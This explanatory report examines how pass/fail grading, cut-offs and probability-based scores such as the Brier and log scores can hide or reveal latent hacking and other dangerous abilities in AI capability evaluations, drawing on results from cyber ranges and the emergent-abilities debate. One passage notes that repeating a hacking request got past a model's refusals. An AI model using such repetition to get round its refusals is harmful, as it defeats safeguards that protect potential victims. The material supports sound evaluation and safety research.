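# How scoring methods hide or reveal latent ability in dangerous capability evaluations

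## What a dangerous capability evaluation measures

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into the systems that run a power grid or making a biological weapon. AI developers run such tests on their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and specialist firms run others. The results inform decisions about who may use a model, what safeguards it needs and, in extreme cases, whether its developer should keep training it.

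*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens a constraint between a particular attacker and a specified harm, so an impressive skill is not enough to make a model dangerous. A model that explains uranium enrichment does little for a private person, who would still lack centrifuges and fissile material, but it may do more for a state that already has laboratories and engineers.

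Tests differ in how much of the path to harm they cover. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers, begins with the least demanding option, comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If that comparison doesn't reassure developers, they may test a single skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as a novice's laboratory technique. The most ambitious tests simulate a long sequence of steps in an attack.

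### From threat scenario to decision

"The Last Ones" is one of these ambitious simulations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built it as a practice network for AI agents, which are models that run commands and react to the results without a person guiding each step. AISI published its best-known results from the network in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

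Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, advise evaluators to settle which decision the test will inform before they run a model, then describe the threat, narrow it to a concrete scenario, and identify the ability the attacker lacks. Their example is a software developer at a power station or waterworks who attacks the employer. The developer can already program and has access to the network, so testing a model on basic coding or on scouting the target from outside would be wasted effort. The hard part, and the part worth testing, is moving from one machine to the next without setting off the security software. The Last Ones uses a similar scenario, in which an attacker who has gained access to a small, weakly defended company network leaves the rest to an agent.

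The scenario determines the task. In The Last Ones, for example, an agent must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network spans four subnets and about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish the task. The network has no active defenders, and agents are not penalized for tripping alarms. Success is therefore evidence that an agent can take control of poorly defended networks, and AISI drew no conclusion from it about well-defended ones.

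The next part is elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, computing budget or further training. AISI directed the model to attack, gave it network access and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) on each attempt. AISI ran ten attempts because a model's behavior varies from one attempt to the next.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average across all ten. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 never did, but averaged 16 steps. If the score is the share of attempts that end in full takeover, the two models get 30% and 0%. If it is the average share of steps completed, the same runs give them 69% and 50%.

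AISI's report ends with the scores. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 is a fairly complete example of how a developer turns scores into a decision. Developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their safety rules require stronger safeguards, and map each threshold to a measurable score, a practice that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a one-line goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and by 1 September it had decided that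 Astra had.

OpenAI relied on more than one score to assess the cyber capabilities of its model Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test's contents might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts watch the model attack a hardened browser and operating system. The company then delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions.

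### Scoring methods, and the two places where pass/fail enters

People who work on evaluations use "scoring rule" in two senses. Loosely, it means any way of turning a model's outputs into a number. In statistics, it means a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened, such as a forecast of a 70% chance of rain against whether it rained. A statistical scoring rule is *proper* if it gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their honest beliefs. From here on, this report uses "scoring method" for the loose sense and "scoring rule" only for the statistical one.

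Pass/fail scoring gives 1 for full success and 0 for everything else. It is the usual way to grade hacking tasks. The evaluators hide a short piece of text, the "flag", where only a successful attacker could read it, and the model passes if it submits the flag. The check takes little effort and gives a clear answer about whether the flag is right. However, the score doesn't show how the model reached its result. A model that came within one command of the flag gets the same 0 as a model that did nothing, and the score is 1 whether the model broke in or found the answer by cheating.

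The same all-or-nothing logic returns when someone has to act on the results. Write *x*ᵢ for the grade of attempt *i*, either 0 or 1. Over *n* attempts the score is the average

*S* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*,

and the verdict is "over the line" if *S* ≥ *c*, where *c* is a cut-off that somebody chose. Published results for The Last Ones show how much hangs on that choice. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, adds a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished in three. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, finished in one of ten, as TechInformed reported from a joint British and American test. The two cut-offs in the table are illustrations; AISI set neither.

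| Model | Full takeovers in 10 attempts | Verdict if *c* = 0.1 | Verdict if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | under | under |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | over | under |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | over | under |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 3 | over | under |
| Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 | over | over |

Each level of scoring discards different information. Grading by full takeover hides all the progress an agent makes before the last step, so a model could improve from completing no steps to an average of 16 and still score zero. Its ability may later seem to jump, even though it improved gradually. Comparing the total with a cut-off *c* hides differences between success rates on the same side of the cut-off. If *c* is 0.5, a model that succeeds three times in ten gets the same verdict as one that never succeeds.

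Pass/fail scoring can still be justified. The scenario is about an attacker taking over a network, and half a takeover may do no damage. Gekker and colleagues also want thresholds that experts can apply to the results without disagreement, since a dispute at that stage does far more harm than one during design. This is a good argument for a clear verdict, because somebody must decide whether to release the model, with or without conditions. It is a weaker argument for grading every attempt pass/fail, because that decision can rest on partial-credit scores as well as on a count of passes and failures.

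A model's score also depends on how successes are counted. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports an average success rate of 59% on one group of tests, up from 27% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For a separate group of 22 smaller challenges, it reports that the model solved 20 at least once. A challenge that the model solves once in many attempts counts in full under the "at least once" method but adds very little to an average.

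### Two sources of latent competence

Latent competence is ability that a model has, or could show with modest effort, but that the reported score does not reflect. It has two sources, which are easy to confuse because both produce the same low score.

Sometimes a model's outputs show an ability that the scoring method discards. In its ten failed attacks, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps per attempt. Scoring by takeovers leaves out these steps, but evaluators can count them from the logs without running the model again.

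In other cases the outputs never showed the ability, because the set-up did not draw it out. In its May report, AISI describes a suite of shorter hacking tasks on which it caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on The Last Ones. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. Re-marking the capped runs could not have revealed this. AISI knows that the cap understates what models can do, but keeps it because success rates on the suite are otherwise too high to estimate how long a task a model can handle.

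*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an older example of this effect. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. A different team then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies an agent with tools and structures its work, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

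If scoring the saved transcripts differently would raise the estimate, the loss lies in the scoring. If only new runs with better tools, more tokens or further training would raise it, the loss lies in elicitation. Repeated attempts fall between the two, since they need new outputs but no change to the set-up. Counting a refusal as a failure can also understate ability, because a model may be able to do a task it declines. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model, occasionally declined a hacking task, and that asking again a few times got round the refusal.

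Re-marking can show how far a model got without showing why it stopped. GLM-5.2, also downloadable, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The distinction matters for prediction because a better scaffold might fix the second weakness but not the first. Later sections treat scoring and elicitation as different problems with different remedies.

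### Arguments from inability

Latent competence matters in practice because developers have often used low scores to justify releasing a model. Their *inability argument* is that the model is safe because it is not capable of causing severe harm, even if someone tries to make it do so. Shah and colleagues write that Google DeepMind would typically use these evaluations to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary capabilities, and hence that no mitigations are needed.

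*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of the argument that a model is unable to cause harm. A team of testers first works out how someone could cause harm with an unrestricted model. The team then designs stand-in tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plans either. The model must fail these tasks even after developers have trained it specifically to pass, and the developers must have grounds to believe that such training brings out whatever ability the model has. The argument also requires that the testers be about as inventive as the people they are imitating, and that the inability last for as long as the model is in use.

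Both sources of latent competence weaken this chain of reasoning. If the scoring method discards partial success, a model recorded as failing the task may be one small improvement away from passing. If elicitation was weak, the model may have been able to pass all along. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a success shows a model can do at least that task, but a failure sets no upper limit on its ability. They allow a modest version of the inability argument when the worry is misuse by people. Evaluators then need to elicit only as much ability as an attacker could, which is feasible in principle if the attackers are amateurs but doubtful if they are states.

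In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a revised safety policy and wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. The company added that passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Slower laboratory trials have not resolved the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends.

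In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. One reason for concern, given in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, was that models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, and the company was relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. If every new model passes a test, or every model fails it, the score no longer changes with ability.

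Harder tests help, though perhaps not for long. AISI spent five months on a tougher network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, took over the network in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 of 11, 12 of 12 and zero, and quotes AISI's chief executive as having expected the network to hold out for much longer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) notes that a configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, though no login credentials. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol looked no different from a model with no hacking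 ability when judged by takeovers alone, and the next model tested from the same developer succeeded in every completed run.

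## How pass/fail scoring turns gradual improvement into a jump

On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved no takeovers, while GPT-6 Astra achieved one in every completed run. Astra may have gained an ability that Sol lacked, but pass/fail grading on a long task can produce the same jump when a model has only become somewhat more reliable at every step.

Take a task with *L* steps. Assume that the model succeeds at each step with probability *q*, that the steps are independent (success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely), and that a single failure ruins the attempt. The chance of completing the task is then *q* multiplied by itself *L* times:

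*P* = *q*ᴸ

For a task of 20 steps, the formula gives these results:

| Success rate per step (*q*) | Steps right on average, out of 20 | Chance of completing the task | Verdict at a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.08% | under |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% | under |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% | under |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% | under |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% | over |

The second column assumes that the model tries all 20 steps even after a mistake, as it does when it writes out the digits of a long sum. The count in that column rises steadily, while the pass rate hardly moves at first and then rises sharply. Raising *q* from 0.70 to 0.71 adds less than 0.03 percentage points to the pass rate, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 adds more than eight.

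A cut-off hides even more of the improvement. If evaluators flag a model once it completes the 20-step task half the time, *q* has to reach 0.5 to the power 1/20, or about 0.966. Below that, they don't flag the model, whether it fails three steps in ten or one in 25. Longer tasks require a higher *q*. A model completes a five-step task half the time when *q* is 0.871, but a 100-step task only when *q* is 0.993.

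### When steps are not independent

Real tasks break these assumptions, and the pass rate can end up higher or lower than the formula implies.

Sometimes an attempt goes well or badly throughout, perhaps because the model chose a good or bad plan at the start. Full success is then more common than the average *q* would imply. Suppose *q* is 0.99 on half of a model's attempts and 0.81 on the other half. The average is 0.90, for which the formula gives a 12% success rate, but the model completes about 42% of its attempts, nearly all of them in the half where *q* is 0.99.

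A single hard step has the opposite effect. If 19 steps each have a 0.99 chance of success and one has a 0.05 chance, the average success rate per step is 94%. Twenty equal steps at that rate would give a pass rate of 31%, but here it is only 4%. If the chance of success on the hard step improves from 0.05 to 0.50, the pass rate rises in direct proportion, from 4% to 41%, without the long flat stretch at the start. So when one step causes most of the failures, compounding cannot explain a sudden rise in the pass rate, and the skill needed for that step must have improved suddenly.

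Agents can also notice a failure and try again. If a model succeeds at each step 70% of the time, giving it three independent tries per step raises that to 97.3%, and the pass rate for a 20-step task rises from 0.08% to 58%. A model that only got better at checking its own work could therefore seem to have made a leap in hacking skill.

AISI's results on The Last Ones, the 32-step practice network, allow a rough test of the formula. If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, a model would complete *q*(1 − *q*ᴸ)/(1 − *q*) steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which corresponds to a *q* of about 0.954 and a takeover rate of about 22%, but it took over the network in none of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, which corresponds to a takeover rate of about 46%, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. With so few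 attempts, both shortfalls could be due to chance. A few unusually hard steps would also make takeovers rarer than the formula predicts, and GLM-5.2 did stall after step 11.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first debated such jumps as part of a more general question, whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend among the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero, while the 13-billion-parameter version scored far better. Versions of Google's LaMDA stayed near zero up to 68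 billion.

One of their cases shows the risk of reading too much into a failure. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it with a single worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which was much larger but not significantly different in design, later beat chance.

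Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring played a part, because requiring an exact match on a long answer can hide a series of small gains. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the probability assigned to the correct answer rose with model size even among smaller models, whose accuracy stayed flat. They did not consider this a full explanation. Jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers, and they could not predict from the rising probabilities how large a model had to be before its accuracy would improve.

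The explanation based on metrics comes mainly from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). The paper starts from the well-established finding that models' average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as they grow. If ℓ is that error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, then that probability, *q*, is e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting *L* tokens right in a row is *q*ᴸ, or about e^(−*L*ℓ). As ℓ falls smoothly, this chance stays near zero and then climbs steeply, and the climb comes later for longer answers. The formula treats tokens as independent, which the paper acknowledges they are not really, but the curve still resembles the published jumps.

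The same formula can be used to estimate accuracy per digit from scores for whole answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites results by Ganguli and colleagues on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer has three digits, the cube roots of these scores imply that the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of individual digits right. For each doubling in size, the score for whole answers rose by about 6 points between the first two models and 19 points between the last two. The implied score per digit rose more slowly over the second interval, by about 13 points per doubling compared with 19 over the first.

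Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted as correct, performance on problems with longer answers seemed to jump as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer. Under this scoring the improvement was gradual, so the jump came entirely from the scoring method.

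Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests. In a hand-made list of jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, more than 92% appeared under two metrics. One gives full marks when the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and the other requires the output to match the target exactly. This figure alone doesn't prove that the metrics created the jumps, because it also depends on how often test designers used those two metrics. Rescoring the results provides better evidence. When they switched LaMDA's multiple-choice results to the Brier score, which grades the probabilities a model assigns to all the options, the jumps disappeared.

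"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" ends with an experiment that created jumps on purpose. The experiment used small image networks whose reconstructions of images improved smoothly as the networks grew. It counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error fell below a cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once. A similar jump appeared in another version, where a network scored only if it classified every image in a sequence correctly.

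Berti and colleagues are not persuaded that this rules out emergence. They argue that edit distance can be a poor measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is one token away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. They add that switching to the Brier score removed jumps on only three LaMDA tasks, and that a rise in accuracy from under 10% to nearly 100% is large however it is plotted. The objection about edit distance matters if the aim is to measure skill at arithmetic, but it is weaker against what Schaeffer and colleagues needed to show, which is that accuracy per digit had been improving all along. They disputed some of the reported jumps without denying that real ones can occur.

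### Too few test items

A small test can make a low success rate look like zero. With *N* items, the lowest score above zero is 1/*N*, so a test of 100 questions cannot record a success rate of 0.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues identified this as a second cause of apparent jumps. When they generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance, even under exact-match marking. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as *q*ᴸ implies.

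The earlier table shows how large a test would have to be to detect low pass rates. At *q* = 0.70, a model completes the 20-step task about once in 1,250 attempts, so it has a 92% chance of recording no successes in 100 attempts. At *q* = 0.80, that chance is still 31%. Tests of hacking agents often involve far fewer attempts, because each one is long and expensive. With only ten attempts, even a model with *q* = 0.90 has more than a one-in-four chance of failing them all. An evaluator could see a score of zero for one model and a clear success rate for the next, even though neither skill nor the true pass rate had jumped between them.

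Adding questions to a test does not reveal gradual improvement if losses on some questions cancel gains on others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes how this can happen with easy and hard questions. Suppose that four successive models score 60%, 50%, 40% and 70% on the easy half of a test, and 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% on the hard half. Their overall scores are 30%, 30%, 30% and 60%. The overall score stays flat until the last model, even though performance on the hard questions rises from the start. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the hard questions may be the ones that matter.

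### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some jumps remain under a continuous measure, so the scoring method does not cause every jump. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and compared their test scores with their pre-training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text in general. On eight of twelve test sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of their size.

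Du and colleagues then rescored two of those sets, both multiple-choice exams, by the probability the model gave to the correct option. The threshold remained even though this measure has no cut-off. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than the score for giving all four options equal probability.

"Jump" is a slightly misleading word for this result, because Du and colleagues found that scores started to improve late but then climbed gradually as the loss continued to fall. If that improvement starts at a stable level of loss, developers can also watch for that level. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small experimental models, in which abilities appeared at roughly the same loss at nearly every size. However, nobody knows the threshold for a new ability until some model has crossed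 it. Du and colleagues also caution that loss values are not directly comparable between models trained on different text. Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in ability on unfamiliar data.

More abrupt changes occur within single training runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They examined ten versions of each size, each trained from a different random seed, which sets the model's initial parameters. In one task, a model had to continue a sequence it had already seen once. The probability it gave to the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Some of the smaller models never learned the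 task, but all ten versions did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models tended to learn it earlier.

The researchers traced the change to attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. When they transplanted the patterns from just after the jump into the copy saved just before it, they recovered most of the ability. The repetition task needed at least two patterns together, one to locate the previous token and one to copy. The mechanism inside the model was therefore all-or-nothing, whatever the metric. These models are very small by current standards, though. Most of the saved copies are also 1,000 training steps apart, so a fairly quick but continuous rise would look instantaneous too.

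Luck may partly determine whether a model makes such a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers, varying only the random seed within each size. They then tested the models on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with models that had largely mastered longer sums in one and the rest in the other. As size increased, the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success, but the proportion of successful models mostly rose gradually, with an abrupt change when networks went from two layers to three. The clusters persisted when the researchers replaced exact-match marking with a continuous measure of each answer's worst-predicted token.

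They also found two clusters in a language model. They randomly reset the final parts of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained 80 versions on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the data, versions of the smaller of two model sizes split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The split also appeared in a continuous measure of error. However, the group near zero had mostly failed to relearn how to give a multiple-choice answer, so the result shows that usable performance can change suddenly, but not quite that knowledge does.

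However, Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks when they analyzed more than 5,000 models on a public leaderboard, according to Berti and colleagues. This does not necessarily contradict the work on single models. If each model jumps at a different size, the average over thousands of them will rise gradually, much as the share of successful seeds did.

The same reasoning applies to overall loss. In their review article *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a theory in which a model learns many separate skills, common ones first and rare ones later. Each skill may appear suddenly, but overall loss falls smoothly because the skills appear at different times. They conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and they consider it an open question which jumps in behavior reflect real changes in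 a model's internal workings.

### Smooth progress and sudden harm

Even if the choice of metric fully explains a jump, and the model's reliability at each step rose steadily, the danger may still have increased suddenly. Someone who needs all 20 steps of an attack gains little from a model with *q* = 0.80 and a great deal from one with *q* = 0.95, because the chance of completing the attack rises from 1.2% to 36%. If only a completed attack does damage, the pass rate is the right measure of harm, and the smooth per-step score understates how quickly the danger grows. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that people could have predicted some jumps, but predictable jumps can do just as much damage.

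In other cases harm begins before the model can complete the task. An intruder who gets halfway through a network may already have copied valuable data. A person can also take over where the model struggles. If *q* is 0.90 and a human expert handles ten of the 20 steps without error, the chance of success rises from 12% to 35%, an increase that a pass/fail test of the model working alone would miss.

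A smooth measure can give evaluators advance notice of a jump. Suppose each model in a series halves the per-step failure rate of the one before, starting from 30%. The first model completes the 20-step task 0.08% of the time, and the next three complete it 3.9%, 21% and 47% of the time. If evaluators give the second model ten attempts, it has about a two-in-three chance of failing all of them. Judged by completed tasks alone, it would probably look as harmless as the first, although a model two generations later will succeed almost half the time. Evaluators who had also measured success at each step would know that the failure rate had halved, and could calculate the completion rate after two more halvings.

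For that calculation to be useful, evaluators need a reasonable estimate of how many steps a real attack takes, and the steps they test have to resemble the real ones. Small errors in *q* also cause large errors in the forecast. If the true value is between 0.93 and 0.97, the pass rate for 20 steps could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. A developer can use the forecast to see that a dangerous level is close, but not to predict reliably which model will reach it. The forecast also comes too late if a single new model makes all the remaining improvement.

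An average over steps gives little warning when one hard step blocks the attack. In the earlier example, improvement at that step raised the pass rate from 4% to 41% but the average success rate per step only from 94% to 97%. Evaluators would need to find the step where attempts fail and track the skill it requires separately.

Even then, the skill may appear without any gradual build-up in the model's outputs. In the Pythia experiments, the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low until the jump. Overall training loss is a poor substitute because, according to Barez and colleagues, a large change in ability may appear as only a small bump in that curve, and most changes are too small to see there at all. They suggest testing every saved copy of the model for specific abilities and looking for changes inside the model, because internal mechanisms sometimes form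 before the behavior they support. So far, researchers have mostly identified those early signs only after working out how the finished model performs the task.

Further training on a task can provide a warning when ordinary scores do not. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues, who found that such training makes an ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. They could use small models to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power, by measuring how far the point at which it appeared shifted as they added training examples.

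## Scoring the probabilities a model assigns to answers

A language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the chance that the model would write that answer, even if it wrote something else. Pass/fail scoring doesn't use these probabilities. If the probability of the correct answer rises from one in a thousand to one in five while a wrong answer stays more likely, the result is a fail both times.

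To grade the probabilities a model assigns, evaluators need a formula, and one of the most common comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring systems gave forecasters a reason to announce something other than what they expected, so he proposed a score that would not.

### The log score and the Brier score

Suppose a question has several options, with the correct one listed first, and a model assigns them the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on. The two standard scores are

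log score = −ln *p*₁

Brier score = (1 − *p*₁)² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score, and zero is perfect. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, which a model gets when it assigns probability 1 to a wrong option, while the log score has no upper limit.

The log score goes back at least to Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952), which suggested a way to encourage accurate probability estimates and linked it to information theory. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology developed such scores into a general method during the 1970s. The standard modern account is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007). It calls a scoring rule strictly proper if any report other than the honest one gets a worse expected score.

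A question with two options is enough to show that both scores meet this condition. Suppose a forecaster believes that the first option is correct with probability *b*, but reports *r*. The expected Brier score is

*b* · 2(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *b*) · 2*r*² = 2(*r* − *b*)² + 2*b*(1 − *b*)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only when *r* equals *b*, so any dishonest report makes the expected score worse. The expected log score is −*b* ln *r* − (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *r*). Its slope is (*r* − *b*) / [*r*(1 − *r*)], which is negative when *r* is below *b* and positive when it is above, so the expected score is again lowest at *r* = *b*.

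Accuracy gives full marks whenever the correct option has the highest probability. If *b* is 0.7, a forecaster who reports any probability above 0.5 can expect to be right 70% of the time, whether the report is 0.51 or 0.99. Reporting *b* itself never lowers the expected score, so accuracy is proper, but it isn't strictly proper because many other reports do equally well.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that averaging the probability of the correct answer, without taking a logarithm, is not a proper score, despite its intuitive appeal. It rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who believes one of two answers has a 0.7 probability of being correct, and reports 0.7, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but a forecaster with the same belief who reports certainty can expect 0.70. The average may still be useful for describing a model's outputs.

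Pre-training pushes language models toward good log scores, because its loss is the log score of the next token, averaged over a very large amount of text. Evaluators apply the same measure when they take the log score of test answers.

### A worked example

The table shows the probabilities three models assign to the options in a four-option question, and the score each would get. The model in the last row has no information about the answer and gives every option the same probability.

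| Model | Correct option | Wrong options | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60, 0.15, 0.15 | 0 | 1.215 | 2.30 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40, 0.125, 0.125 | 0 | 0.614 | 1.05 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.35, 0.10, 0.10 | 1 | 0.445 | 0.80 |
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 on average | 0.750 | 1.39 |

Accuracy marks A and B wrong and C right. Under the other two scores, about four-fifths of the improvement from A to C comes between A and B, where accuracy doesn't change. B scores better than guessing even though its answer is wrong, which suggests that it has learned something relevant. A scores worse than guessing because it assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. One question is weak evidence, since B may have given the correct option extra probability for irrelevant reasons, but a similar pattern over hundreds of questions would be hard to explain by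 chance.

The log score is more useful than the Brier score when the correct answer is still very unlikely. Suppose its probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and a single wrong option has the rest. The log score halves, from 9.21 to 4.61, but the Brier score only falls from 2.00 to 1.96. An evaluator watching for the first signs of an ability could easily miss the change in the Brier score. But a few extreme answers can dominate an average log score. A model that gives the correct option a one-in-a-million chance gets 13.8 on that question, ten times the score for guessing.

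### Why accuracy is hard to predict

If probability scores reveal progress that accuracy hides, they should also make it easier to predict what larger models will do. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that the simplest version of the log score follows scale closely but the Brier score does not, even though the Brier score had removed some apparent jumps in the 2023 paper on emergent abilities.

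The researchers tested five families of openly available models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Each family included models, or copies saved during training, that had been trained with different amounts of computing power. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a family's scores and the computing power used in training. A correlation near 1 means that more computing power almost always went with a better score on that question.

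They then followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a mark. It begins with the logarithm of the probability that the model would write the correct option, out of all the text it could possibly write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this number had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power on about 90% of questions. Converting the logarithms back into probabilities leaves the models in the same order, so it doesn't affect rank correlations. Next, the software ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one:

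share of correct option = *P*(correct option) / sum of *P* over all listed options

After this step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Computing the Brier score from the rescaled probabilities made little further difference, but computing accuracy reduced the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The ranking of the metrics held in at least 82% of cases across benchmarks, model families and several ways of summarizing the correlations.

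The rescaling does so much damage because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options, which can also rise as models grow. The invented example below uses a question with two listed options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the correct option | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Probability of writing the wrong option | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Log score, out of all possible text | 6.91 | 4.61 |
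| Correct option's share of the two | 33% | 25% |
| Log score, out of the two options | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Brier score, out of the two options | 0.889 | 1.125 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |

The larger model is ten times as likely to write the correct option, but 15 times as likely to write the wrong one. Its log score therefore improves when the calculation includes all possible text, while its Brier score gets worse. The log score also gets worse if it covers only the two options, so the result depends on whether the wrong options enter the calculation rather than on whether the score uses a logarithm or a square.

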